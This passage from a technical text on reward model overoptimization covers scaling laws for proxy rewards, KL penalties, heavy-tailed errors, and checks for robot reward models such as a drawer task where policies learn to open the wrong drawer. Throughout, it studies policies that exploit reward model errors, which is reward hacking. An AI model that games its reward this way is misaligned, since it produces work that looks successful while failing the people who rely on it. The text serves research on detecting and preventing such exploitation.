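The reward model makes the opposite error with the cartwheel, scoring a good behaviour too low. If the cartwheel had scored 0.70, like the natural walk, its share would have risen to 2.4% at λ = 4. At its actual score of 0.30, its share halves at λ = 4, and at λ = 40 it appears fewer than twice in a billion rollouts. Losing it barely changes the share of good motion, because cartwheels were already rare. Tracking both the mean score and the share of good motion would therefore not reveal that training had removed a good behaviour.

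Real training only approximates the tilt. A network's weights affect many behaviours at once, and a policy that trains for long enough can make motions that the starting policy almost never made.

### Overoptimization curves

The rise and fall in the example also occur in real training. To trace the curve, researchers need the true reward at many stages of training, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In 2022 Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to text prompts, reserved a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded the gold score throughout.

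They used two methods. Best-of-n selection moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score R well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

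The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, so it declines more slowly. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

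Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, and in both formulas b fell steadily as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but the pattern was less simple. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same ones didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

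Because independent normal errors can't make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to behaviour outside the range of the comparisons. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. The spinning arm and the misplaced spoon in Tien and colleagues' experiments are examples of the same problem. But the gold model was itself a reward model, so the curves leave out any damage from people's own mistakes and biases.

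Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the missing pattern for data. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the policy may spend, and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the improvement in true reward is at most

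$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit in K arises because the policy can't improve much without moving away from where it started. The limit in M comes from the same selection effect as before. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best anyone can do is pick the best suitable one among them. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises this ceiling by only about 40%. Letting the KL divergence grow far beyond the logarithm of the number of comparisons brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

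The mathematical model assumes that comparing some answers gives no information about others, which is false for a neural network. The square-root-of-logarithm pattern still closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. In these experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the reward models trained on them had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

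The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* uses the tilt formula in reverse. It computes a reward from the ratio between the policy and the starting policy, and fits that reward to the comparisons by adjusting the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used this and two related methods to train policies to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. The share of comparisons that the policies won rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve. With weak penalties, policies often performed best after a quarter of the data. Small policies overoptimised more than large ones, unlike in the 2022 work, perhaps because the policy here is also the reward model.

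A falling curve also complicates the choice between reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies using language models that compared pairs of stories as judges. They rated the policies on the Elo scale with a larger judge they had fitted to Reddit votes. One of the training judges was a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained on preferences and reasoned before giving its verdict. The rating of the policy trained with it peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with a version of the same judge that had no preference training was rated 542. Whether the preference-trained judge looked better or worse than the untrained one therefore depended on when policy training stopped.

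### Overoptimization with written criteria

Many developers now have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. This grader is still an imperfect substitute for the true reward, although it is not a network fitted to comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate set of difficult health questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers. The stronger model cost 20 times as much per word, which made it too expensive to grade every rollout during training.

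Both graders' scores rose at first. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training grader's score on the same test questions kept climbing, to 72%. On science questions the stronger grader's score fell much more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. The decline could come from the stronger grader's errors changing as the policy changed, but not from it being stricter by a fixed amount. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers and found that they had become more uniform and template-like.

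Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all the answers to a prompt. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then doesn't earn a reward every time. Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science ones. The peaks hardly changed, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the remedy slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. A developer who can regularly check the policy with a stronger grader could do about as well by keeping the version that scored highest.

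### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting point, but it is less clear whether it improves the gold score at a given distance. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly found much the same exploitation in newer models at four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 as with no penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), however, reports that the penalty worked reasonably well. The paper's own method, which discourages large gradients during training, worked better, especially when the reward model was less accurate.

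The penalty can also favour an exploit over good behaviour that started out rarer. In the motion example, a policy that only glides has a KL divergence of log(1/0.09), or 2.4, compared with 4.6 for one that only does cartwheels. Going from the best mixture, at λ = 8, to the one with 77% gliding raises the divergence only from 1.0 to 1.7. A penalty strong enough to prevent this shift would have to be set almost exactly right, since a much stronger one would leave most of the jitter in place.

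The starting mixture matters even more when the reward is pass or fail. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every accepted rollout by the same factor, so the ratio of correct answers to accepted exploits does not change. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made exploits rarer among the accepted answers, because what the policy learned on some prompts carried over to others. A penalty weight of 0.3 pulled the policy back to its original mixture, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the starting mixture is better than the one training would reach without it.

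A more extreme failure is possible when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors from *heavy-tailed* ones, for which the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy can then raise its average score by 10 by producing rollouts with errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time. Such rollouts were originally one in a billion, but they are still rare enough under the new policy that the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If the errors are above a million, one such rollout in 100,000 is enough, and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. The policy's average score is still 10 points higher, but it is no better than the starting policy because nearly all its rollouts are the same as before.

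No penalty weight can rule this out, because the policy can always get more score for less divergence by using rarer and larger errors. In terms of the tilt, Z is infinite and no best policy exists. Light-tailed errors don't allow this. If the probability of an error above x is e^(−x), raising the average by 10 through errors above 1,000 takes a divergence of about 10, and using larger errors doesn't reduce it. Capping the reward also prevents the problem, but it removes real differences above the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading policy that would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

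They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors, though one of the tests was ambiguous. A deliberate search found some high-scoring text, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 for a gain of less than 0.03. Both models are small and now old, and this kind of search can miss rare cases.

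Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. In the 2022 experiments, however, the gold scores fell. If the errors in those reward models were also light-tailed, they were probably not independent of the true reward.

A reward model's errors can depend on the true reward in subtle ways. In one of their counterexamples, the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad rollouts exactly, but its errors on ordinary rollouts, whose true reward is within 1 of the mean, have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. About one rollout in a billion is excellent and scores above 6, while roughly one in a thousand is ordinary and scores above 6 because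 of a large positive error. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore returns ordinary rollouts almost every time, so the average true reward never rises more than 1 above its starting value, however high the scores go.

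## Testing a reward model before training on it

Engineers can look for a reward model's errors before they train any policy on it. The test that takes the least work uses comparisons they already have. Other tests need labels for different kinds of failure, altered copies of existing behaviour, a search for errors, or new rollouts from the starting policy.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The usual test is to set aside some human comparisons before fitting the reward model, then count how often it scores the preferred behaviour higher. In three robot tasks studied by Tien and colleagues, reward models got 93% to 98% of such comparisons right, but the policies trained on them still failed. Three tasks are too few to show how informative this accuracy is in general.

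Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured this for language models. They fitted ten reward models to one set of comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn then played the part of the true reward r, while the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 resulting pairs, they measured how accurately the substitute ranked answers and how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved by training on it:

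$$\frac{J_r(\pi_{\hat r}) - J_r(\pi_0)}{J_r(\pi_r) - J_r(\pi_0)}.$$

Here J is the average reward as before, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were trained with identical settings, one on the substitute and one on the true reward. A value of 1 means that the policy trained on the substitute reaches the same J as the one trained on the true reward.

More accurate reward models tended to give better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Under strong selection, some caused almost no decline in the true reward, while others caused a clear one. If all errors were independent and normal, accuracy would determine the outcome.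 An accuracy of 75%, for example, would always mean that half of a selected rollout's lead in score was real.

For reinforcement learning, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs was most informative when the better answer in each pair came from the top of the quality range and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-n selection, pairs from the middle and bottom were more informative. This is probably because reinforcement learning changes the policy more, so the reward model soon has to rank mostly good answers.

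A poorly chosen test can be almost useless. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 test designs on 14 reward models for mathematics, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. It measured overoptimization as the area between the reward model's curve and the true reward's curve under increasingly strong best-of-n selection, divided by the area under the true reward's curve. Measuring this directly took more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, so a test that predicted it with far fewer runs would be valuable.

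One design followed the mathematics part of RewardBench, a common benchmark, and paired correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 not trained on human feedback. Its results explained only 3% of the variation in overoptimization for one of the two policies in the study. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), while machine-written step-by-step solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could do well by judging length. A better design explained 94% of the variation. It used three correct and three wrong solutions to each problem, all from a random mix of language models, and counted a success only if every correct solution outscored every wrong one.

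A design that explained about 90% of the variation in overoptimization under best-of-n selection explained only 74% of the variation in reinforcement learning results, while another design explained more than 83% of the variation in those results. The newer benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) also predicts best-of-n results well, but how well it predicts reinforcement learning results depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. It also cites evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's answers affects training. Accuracy doesn't measure that spread because it depends only on the order of the scores.

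Full training runs are expensive, so *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) predicts their results from how well a reward model does on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks contain other models' outputs, whereas training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs, so benchmark accuracy may be misleading. Wen and colleagues found that testing on the policy's own outputs did not reliably help. The correlation between accuracy and later performance rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for reinforcement learning but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n selection. Overall accuracy may be too coarse a measure, whichever model produced the outputs.

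### Accuracy by kind of failure

Video reward models for robots show what an overall figure can miss. Lee and colleagues' RoboReward rates a video from 1 to 5 on how well the robot followed a written instruction. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained Robometer on more than a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. For each frame, it estimates how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. Successful demonstrations provide the progress labels. Failed attempts usually have none, so Liang and colleagues paired them with successes at the same task and trained the model to pick the better video.

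Another version of the model learned only to predict progress. On videos of successful attempts in new scenes, both versions' estimates rose almost steadily with time, with correlations of 0.93 for the progress-only version and 0.94 for the full one. The two versions differed clearly only when they had to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the full version scored 0.64 and the progress-only version 0.31.

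A test that includes failures can still miss an important kind of failure. Luo and colleagues' CriticHack evaluation uses a simulated task in which a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task, the rollout counts as a *wrong-object failure*. The reward models receive eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". The researchers determine the outcome from the drawers' positions in the simulator, which the reward models do not receive.

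The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues trained it further on Robometer's estimate of success, using 5,040 rollouts per run, and tested the resulting policies on 512 fixed starting conditions. In control runs, they used the simulator's own measure of task completion instead. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs each for Robometer and the control, and three for the others.

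| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The published method rewards progress at each step and treats the task as finished once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In the control, the same policy and training algorithm learned the task with little increase in wrong-object failures, so the learned rewards caused the additional wrong-object failures in the other runs. Judged by success rate alone, all these rewards would have appeared to work.

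Robometer's accuracy also looked good on the starting policy's rollouts, where its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

This figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure. Write S for successes, W for wrong-object failures and N for all other failures, and let A be the AUROC between two groups. Then

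$$A_{S,\,\text{all failures}} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)A_{S,N},$$

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy failed 424 times and opened the wrong drawer in 72 of those, so λ is 0.17. Filling in the measured values gives

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.85.$$

Robometer's scores barely separated successes from wrong-object failures, but they clearly separated successes from the other failures, most of which made little progress. Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

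On a second drawer layout, with a policy that already had some training on learned rewards, Robometer did usually score wrong-object failures above successes. Across about 21,000 rollouts from before, during and after training, its AUROC was 0.81 overall but only 0.37 between successes and wrong-object failures. Of the 16 rollouts it scored highest, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

Liang and colleagues had already found this kind of error in RoboReward, which often gave a robot the highest score for picking up the wrong object. When they trained a physical robot on a one-stage task, its success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. Robometer was the better reward model on that task, but the comparison could not show that it made the same error on other tasks.

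### Altered behaviour and altered instructions

Another kind of test makes one change whose effect on the correct score is known. For example, adding noise to a good motion should lower its score, and so should freezing the frames of a video meant to show movement.

Luo and colleagues had Robometer rescore 3,584 stored drawer rollouts under several instructions, without changing the videos. The table shows Robometer's average estimate of the probability of success for each instruction.

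| Instruction | Rollouts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Asking for the top drawer should have reversed the order of the two groups, but the gap in favour of the middle drawer grew. Asking for the cup reduced both scores almost to zero. Robometer's score therefore depended on the type of task but did not correctly reflect which drawer the instruction named. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, with an average of 4.91 out of 5 for opening the middle one and 4.83 for opening the top one.

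This test needed no new rollouts, and it suggested what was missing from the training data. Robometer's training had included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples, in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. They also tried a quick correction, subtracting the score under the "top drawer" instruction from the score under the correct one, but the corrected score ranked most wrong-object failures above successes.

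For text, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) padded answers with unnecessary words, capitalised harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words. None of these changes should affect which of two answers is better, so any drop in accuracy shows that the reward model relies on superficial features. Such tests take little effort to run, but they cover only the weaknesses that someone has thought of.

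### Searching for misscored answers

Pathmanathan and Huang also developed REFORM, an automated search for good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high. It doesn't need a list of suspected weaknesses.

The search for an underrated good answer uses a language model that has learned to give good answers. At each step, it considers only the few tokens that this model rates most likely and adds the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest reward score, with an adjustment for fluency. The finished answer should still be good, because a good policy could plausibly have chosen every token in it. The search for an overrated bad answer uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks the tokens that raise the score. A new good answer is kept only if it scores below the bad answer in the original pair, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the good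 one.

REFORM found underrated good answers that two other methods mostly missed. Those methods, random edits and prompting a large language model to vary chosen attributes of an answer, could find overrated bad answers. Finding underrated good answers is useful because underrated behaviour is so hard to notice during training.

The weak point is the assumption that good answers stay good and bad answers stay bad when they are altered. Pushing a good model towards low scores may make its answer worse, in which case the low score is correct. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check this when evaluating the search, but they used the search results directly for retraining. They suggest that human judges could label the results first.

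They ran the search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already predicted best, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence what it learns. Adding the errors they found increased one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. After retraining, the four alterations reduced accuracy less on average, although the result for capitalisation was slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, differences that small could be due to chance.

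A search can find errors in a reward model, but it can't show that a policy will learn to exploit them during training. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, found high-scoring text that was too improbable to be of much use to a policy. Judging the danger also requires knowing which outputs the policy is likely to produce.

### Scoring the starting policy's own rollouts

Under the exponential tilt, weak optimisation makes a class of behaviour more common if its mean score is above the mean for all rollouts. On the drawer task, Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-object failures 0.61 and all its rollouts 0.32. Both classes scored far above average, so the rule predicts that both will grow at the expense of the other, low-scoring failures. This happened in tests on the second drawer layout, where, across five training runs, 302 rollouts that had been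 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a four-step check:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

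The check took 120 to 512 rollouts in the studies, about a tenth or less of a training run. A simulator can label the rollouts, and for a physical robot, a person can label them by watching videos.

The fourth step requires deciding which rollouts a failure would replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, so the comparison is with the overall mean. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, it usually went to the same place and stacked the other one. Stacking the decoy therefore mostly replaced stacking the target, so the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes.

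Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from the second of two positions, regardless of which cube it was. With a near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted more decoy stacks. During training, they rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the rule predicted no increase, and training eliminated decoy stacks.

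A third stacking study put the target in the first position and used both decoy colours. With the blue decoy, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on where that cube had been. Because the policy chose one position for both colours, the researchers combined the scores and correctly predicted no increase. If they had applied the rule to each colour separately, they would have wrongly predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall with the near-red decoy.

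The table shows all nine predictions. The last column is the percentage-point change in the wrong-object rate compared with control runs on the true reward.

| Task | Reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing rollouts | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object rate | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
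| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second layout | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
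| Stacking, both decoys in second position | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

\* The researchers made these two predictions after training and the other seven before it.

All nine predictions held, but they depended on choosing the right comparison. In the two stacking studies where training with Robometer removed the decoy stacks, those stacks had initially scored above the overall means of 0.34 and 0.30, so the drawer version of the check would have given a false alarm both times. Using the check on a new task requires knowing how the policy makes its choices, which here took an extra experiment with swapped cubes.

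A larger set of simpler experiments tested the size of the effect by freezing the policy and training only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs that led the policy to behave in different ways. Across 26 combinations of task, reward and training method, the tilt's predictions of the change in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. On the drawer task with Robometer, predictions from a version of the rule that used only mean scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the changes. The starting AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.10, so even accuracy measured separately for each kind of failure was a poor predictor of the effect of training.

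### Repairing the reward

When the check predicts an increase in failures, gentler training only delays it. On the second drawer layout, wrong-object failures were already more common a quarter of the way through training, and they kept increasing as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Luo and colleagues instead removed the part of the score earned by moving the wrong object. After each simulated rollout, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position and left the robot and the named objects where they were. They then rendered the eight camera frames again and had Robometer score the new images. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer back where it started, so the attempt no longer looked like progress. This repair needs no labels or reward model retraining.

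With re-rendered frames, stacking success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks disappeared. On the drawer task, the results closely matched training on true task completion. When the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, wrong-object failures increased as before, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm. Of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer rollouts, 85 had moved another drawer further than that, and training on this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

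The team then tested policies from the simulated drawer task on a physical Franka Research 3 robot arm, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on re-rendered Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

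Training on Robometer almost tripled wrong-object failures, even though success also rose. These failures were 14 percentage points more common than in policies trained on true completion (95% interval about 4 to 25). Robometer also overrated wrong-object failures in real videos. It gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all of that policy's trials, so the check would have predicted the increase from these videos alone.

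The repair relies on a simulator that can reset objects and on instructions that name everything the robot should move. Fetching a cup from a closed cupboard would probably need a different rule, because the robot has to open a door that the instruction may not mention. Re-rendering also hides side effects. If the robot opens the correct drawer and also opens another, the new frames show only the correct one open.

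### What the check can miss

The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and one task on a physical robot. In both simulated tasks, the main failure was easy to predict because the scene contained an obvious wrong object. Few people would have thought to label arms that fold up and spin, as happened in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task. Watching the highest-scoring rollouts before deciding what to label may help. On the second drawer layout, the top 16 would have revealed the problem.

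The rule is also only a first-order approximation, so it predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's drawer rollouts until their average score rose as much as it had in training on Robometer. This predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the average rise across eight training runs was 10.2. Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In one of the selector experiments, successes on the drawer task fell from 12 of 64 rollouts to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

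Behaviour that is missing from the starting rollouts is a more serious problem. If an exploit occurs once in a thousand rollouts, a sample of 512 will miss it about 60% of the time. Training can also create behaviour that the starting policy would never produce, and reweighting the starting rollouts can't predict such behaviour.

The same rule applies to good behaviour that scores too low. If evaluators labelled different kinds of success as well as failures, they could see which kinds scored below the rollouts they competed with and so would become rarer. In the motion example, this would have shown before training that cartwheels were at risk, but only if the starting policy had produced enough of them to score. The test therefore can't identify this risk for good behaviour that the policy has yet to produce.

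## Adding an exploration bonus to a learned reward

An *exploration bonus* is extra reward for behaviour that is new or that a model is uncertain about. Engineers can add it to the reward model's score during training to encourage the policy to try unfamiliar behaviour.

Without a bonus, the policy seldom earns reward for good behaviour that it rarely tries. Labellers also seldom see this behaviour, so they have few chances to correct a score that is too low, as in the hot stove effect.

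In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies on games where points are hard to find. Policies trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and collecting more comparisons didn't help in Hero. The labels were accurate because a program produced them from the game's score. But when a policy rarely scores, many pairs show two clips without any points, and a tie gives the reward model little to learn from.

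### Kinds of bonus

The oldest kind of bonus rewards rare situations. If a policy has been in a situation n times, it might receive a bonus proportional to 1/√n, which falls to a tenth of its original size after 100 visits. Robots and language models almost never meet exactly the same situation twice, so practical versions estimate rarity, for example from the distance to the most similar earlier situations. The estimate depends on what counts as similar. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) grouped long mathematical solutions by a numerical summary of each text and counted how often each group came up. Most solutions landed in the same group or in neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

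Another kind of exploration bonus uses a network that learns to predict what will happen next, and the policy earns a bonus wherever the prediction is poor. Errors are large in unfamiliar situations and shrink with repetition. If the outcome is random, however, the network never learns to predict it, and the policy can keep collecting the bonus. *Random network distillation* avoids this by training the network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights, which is always the same for a given input.

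Ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several models fitted to the same task, can also serve as a bonus. Models that predict the next situation disagree where the physics is unfamiliar, while reward models disagree where the human comparisons don't settle the score. A robot may have closed a drawer thousands of times, leaving a count-based bonus close to zero. But if nobody ever compared a gentle close with a slam, the reward models may still disagree about which is better. Conversely, a change of lighting produces unfamiliar camera images but may not change any of the reward models' scores.

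These kinds of bonus overlap to some extent. Dai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear setting, the disagreement among estimates of future reward approximates a count-based bonus when each estimate is fitted to a different sample of the data. None of these bonuses measures whether the new behaviour is good.

### The five motions with a bonus

Suppose that engineers train the invented motion generator at tilt strength 4 and add a bonus of 0.5 for each of the two rare motions, the good cartwheel and the limb-twisting spin, which both started at 1%. People then label the new rollouts, the reward model learns to give the cartwheel 0.80 and the spin 0.10, and the engineers remove the bonus.

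| | Original score | No bonus | With bonus | New labels, bonus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jittery walk | 0.20 | 22.7% | 20.0% | 22.3% |
| Natural walk | 0.70 | 48.5% | 42.8% | 47.7% |
| Gliding walk | 0.75 | 26.7% | 23.5% | 26.2% |
| Good cartwheel | 0.30 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Limb-twisting spin | 0.60 | 1.6% | 10.6% | 0.2% |
| **Share of good motion** | | 49% | 46% | 51% |

On its own, the bonus makes the policy slightly worse. Both rare motions become about 6.5 times as common, but the spin remains 3.3 times as common as the cartwheel because equal bonuses don't change the reward model's ordering. The cartwheel would need a bonus 0.3 larger than the spin's to become as common, and a measure of novelty doesn't show which motion should get the larger bonus.

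The improvement comes from the labels. The bonus raises the chance that a batch of 100 rollouts contains at least one cartwheel for people to judge from 39% to 96%. Once the reward model has learned from those judgements, the cartwheel keeps its larger share without any bonus, while the spin falls well below its starting share.

Training with a frozen reward model cannot achieve the results in the last column of the table. The bonus only gives the policy more chances to produce behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly, and stronger optimisation makes this worse. At a tilt strength of 8, the same bonus would raise the spin to 40% of all rollouts and lower the share of good motion from 57% to 36%. A real bonus would shrink as the spin became common, which would limit the damage. But exploration may lead the policy to high-scoring exploits it would otherwise have missed, and these still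 score highly after the bonus has gone.

An exploration bonus can help without new labels if the reward model already scores a rare behaviour correctly and the policy has trouble finding it. The benefit depends on new labels if the reward model underrates the behaviour.

### Disagreement among reward models

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a bonus from reward models' disagreement and called the method RUNE. Three networks learn from the same comparisons, but they start from different random weights and process the comparisons in different random batches. When the policy takes action a in situation s, it receives

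$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \operatorname{mean}_i\,\hat r_i(s,a) + b_t\,\operatorname{std}_i\,\hat r_i(s,a), \qquad b_t = b_0\,(1-\rho)^t.$$

The first term is the networks' average score, and the second is the standard deviation of their scores multiplied by a weight that decays with the training step t. Each network's score lies between −1 and 1, and the initial weight b₀ was 0.05, so the bonus is never much more than 0.05. The researchers tried three decay rates ρ, which halve the weight after about 700, 7,000 or 70,000 steps.

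After each round of labelling, the system recalculates the scores and bonuses of all its stored experience. The bonus for a behaviour therefore disappears once new labels bring the three networks into agreement about it. The system also uses disagreement to choose which clips to label, so the bonus and the labels target the same behaviour.

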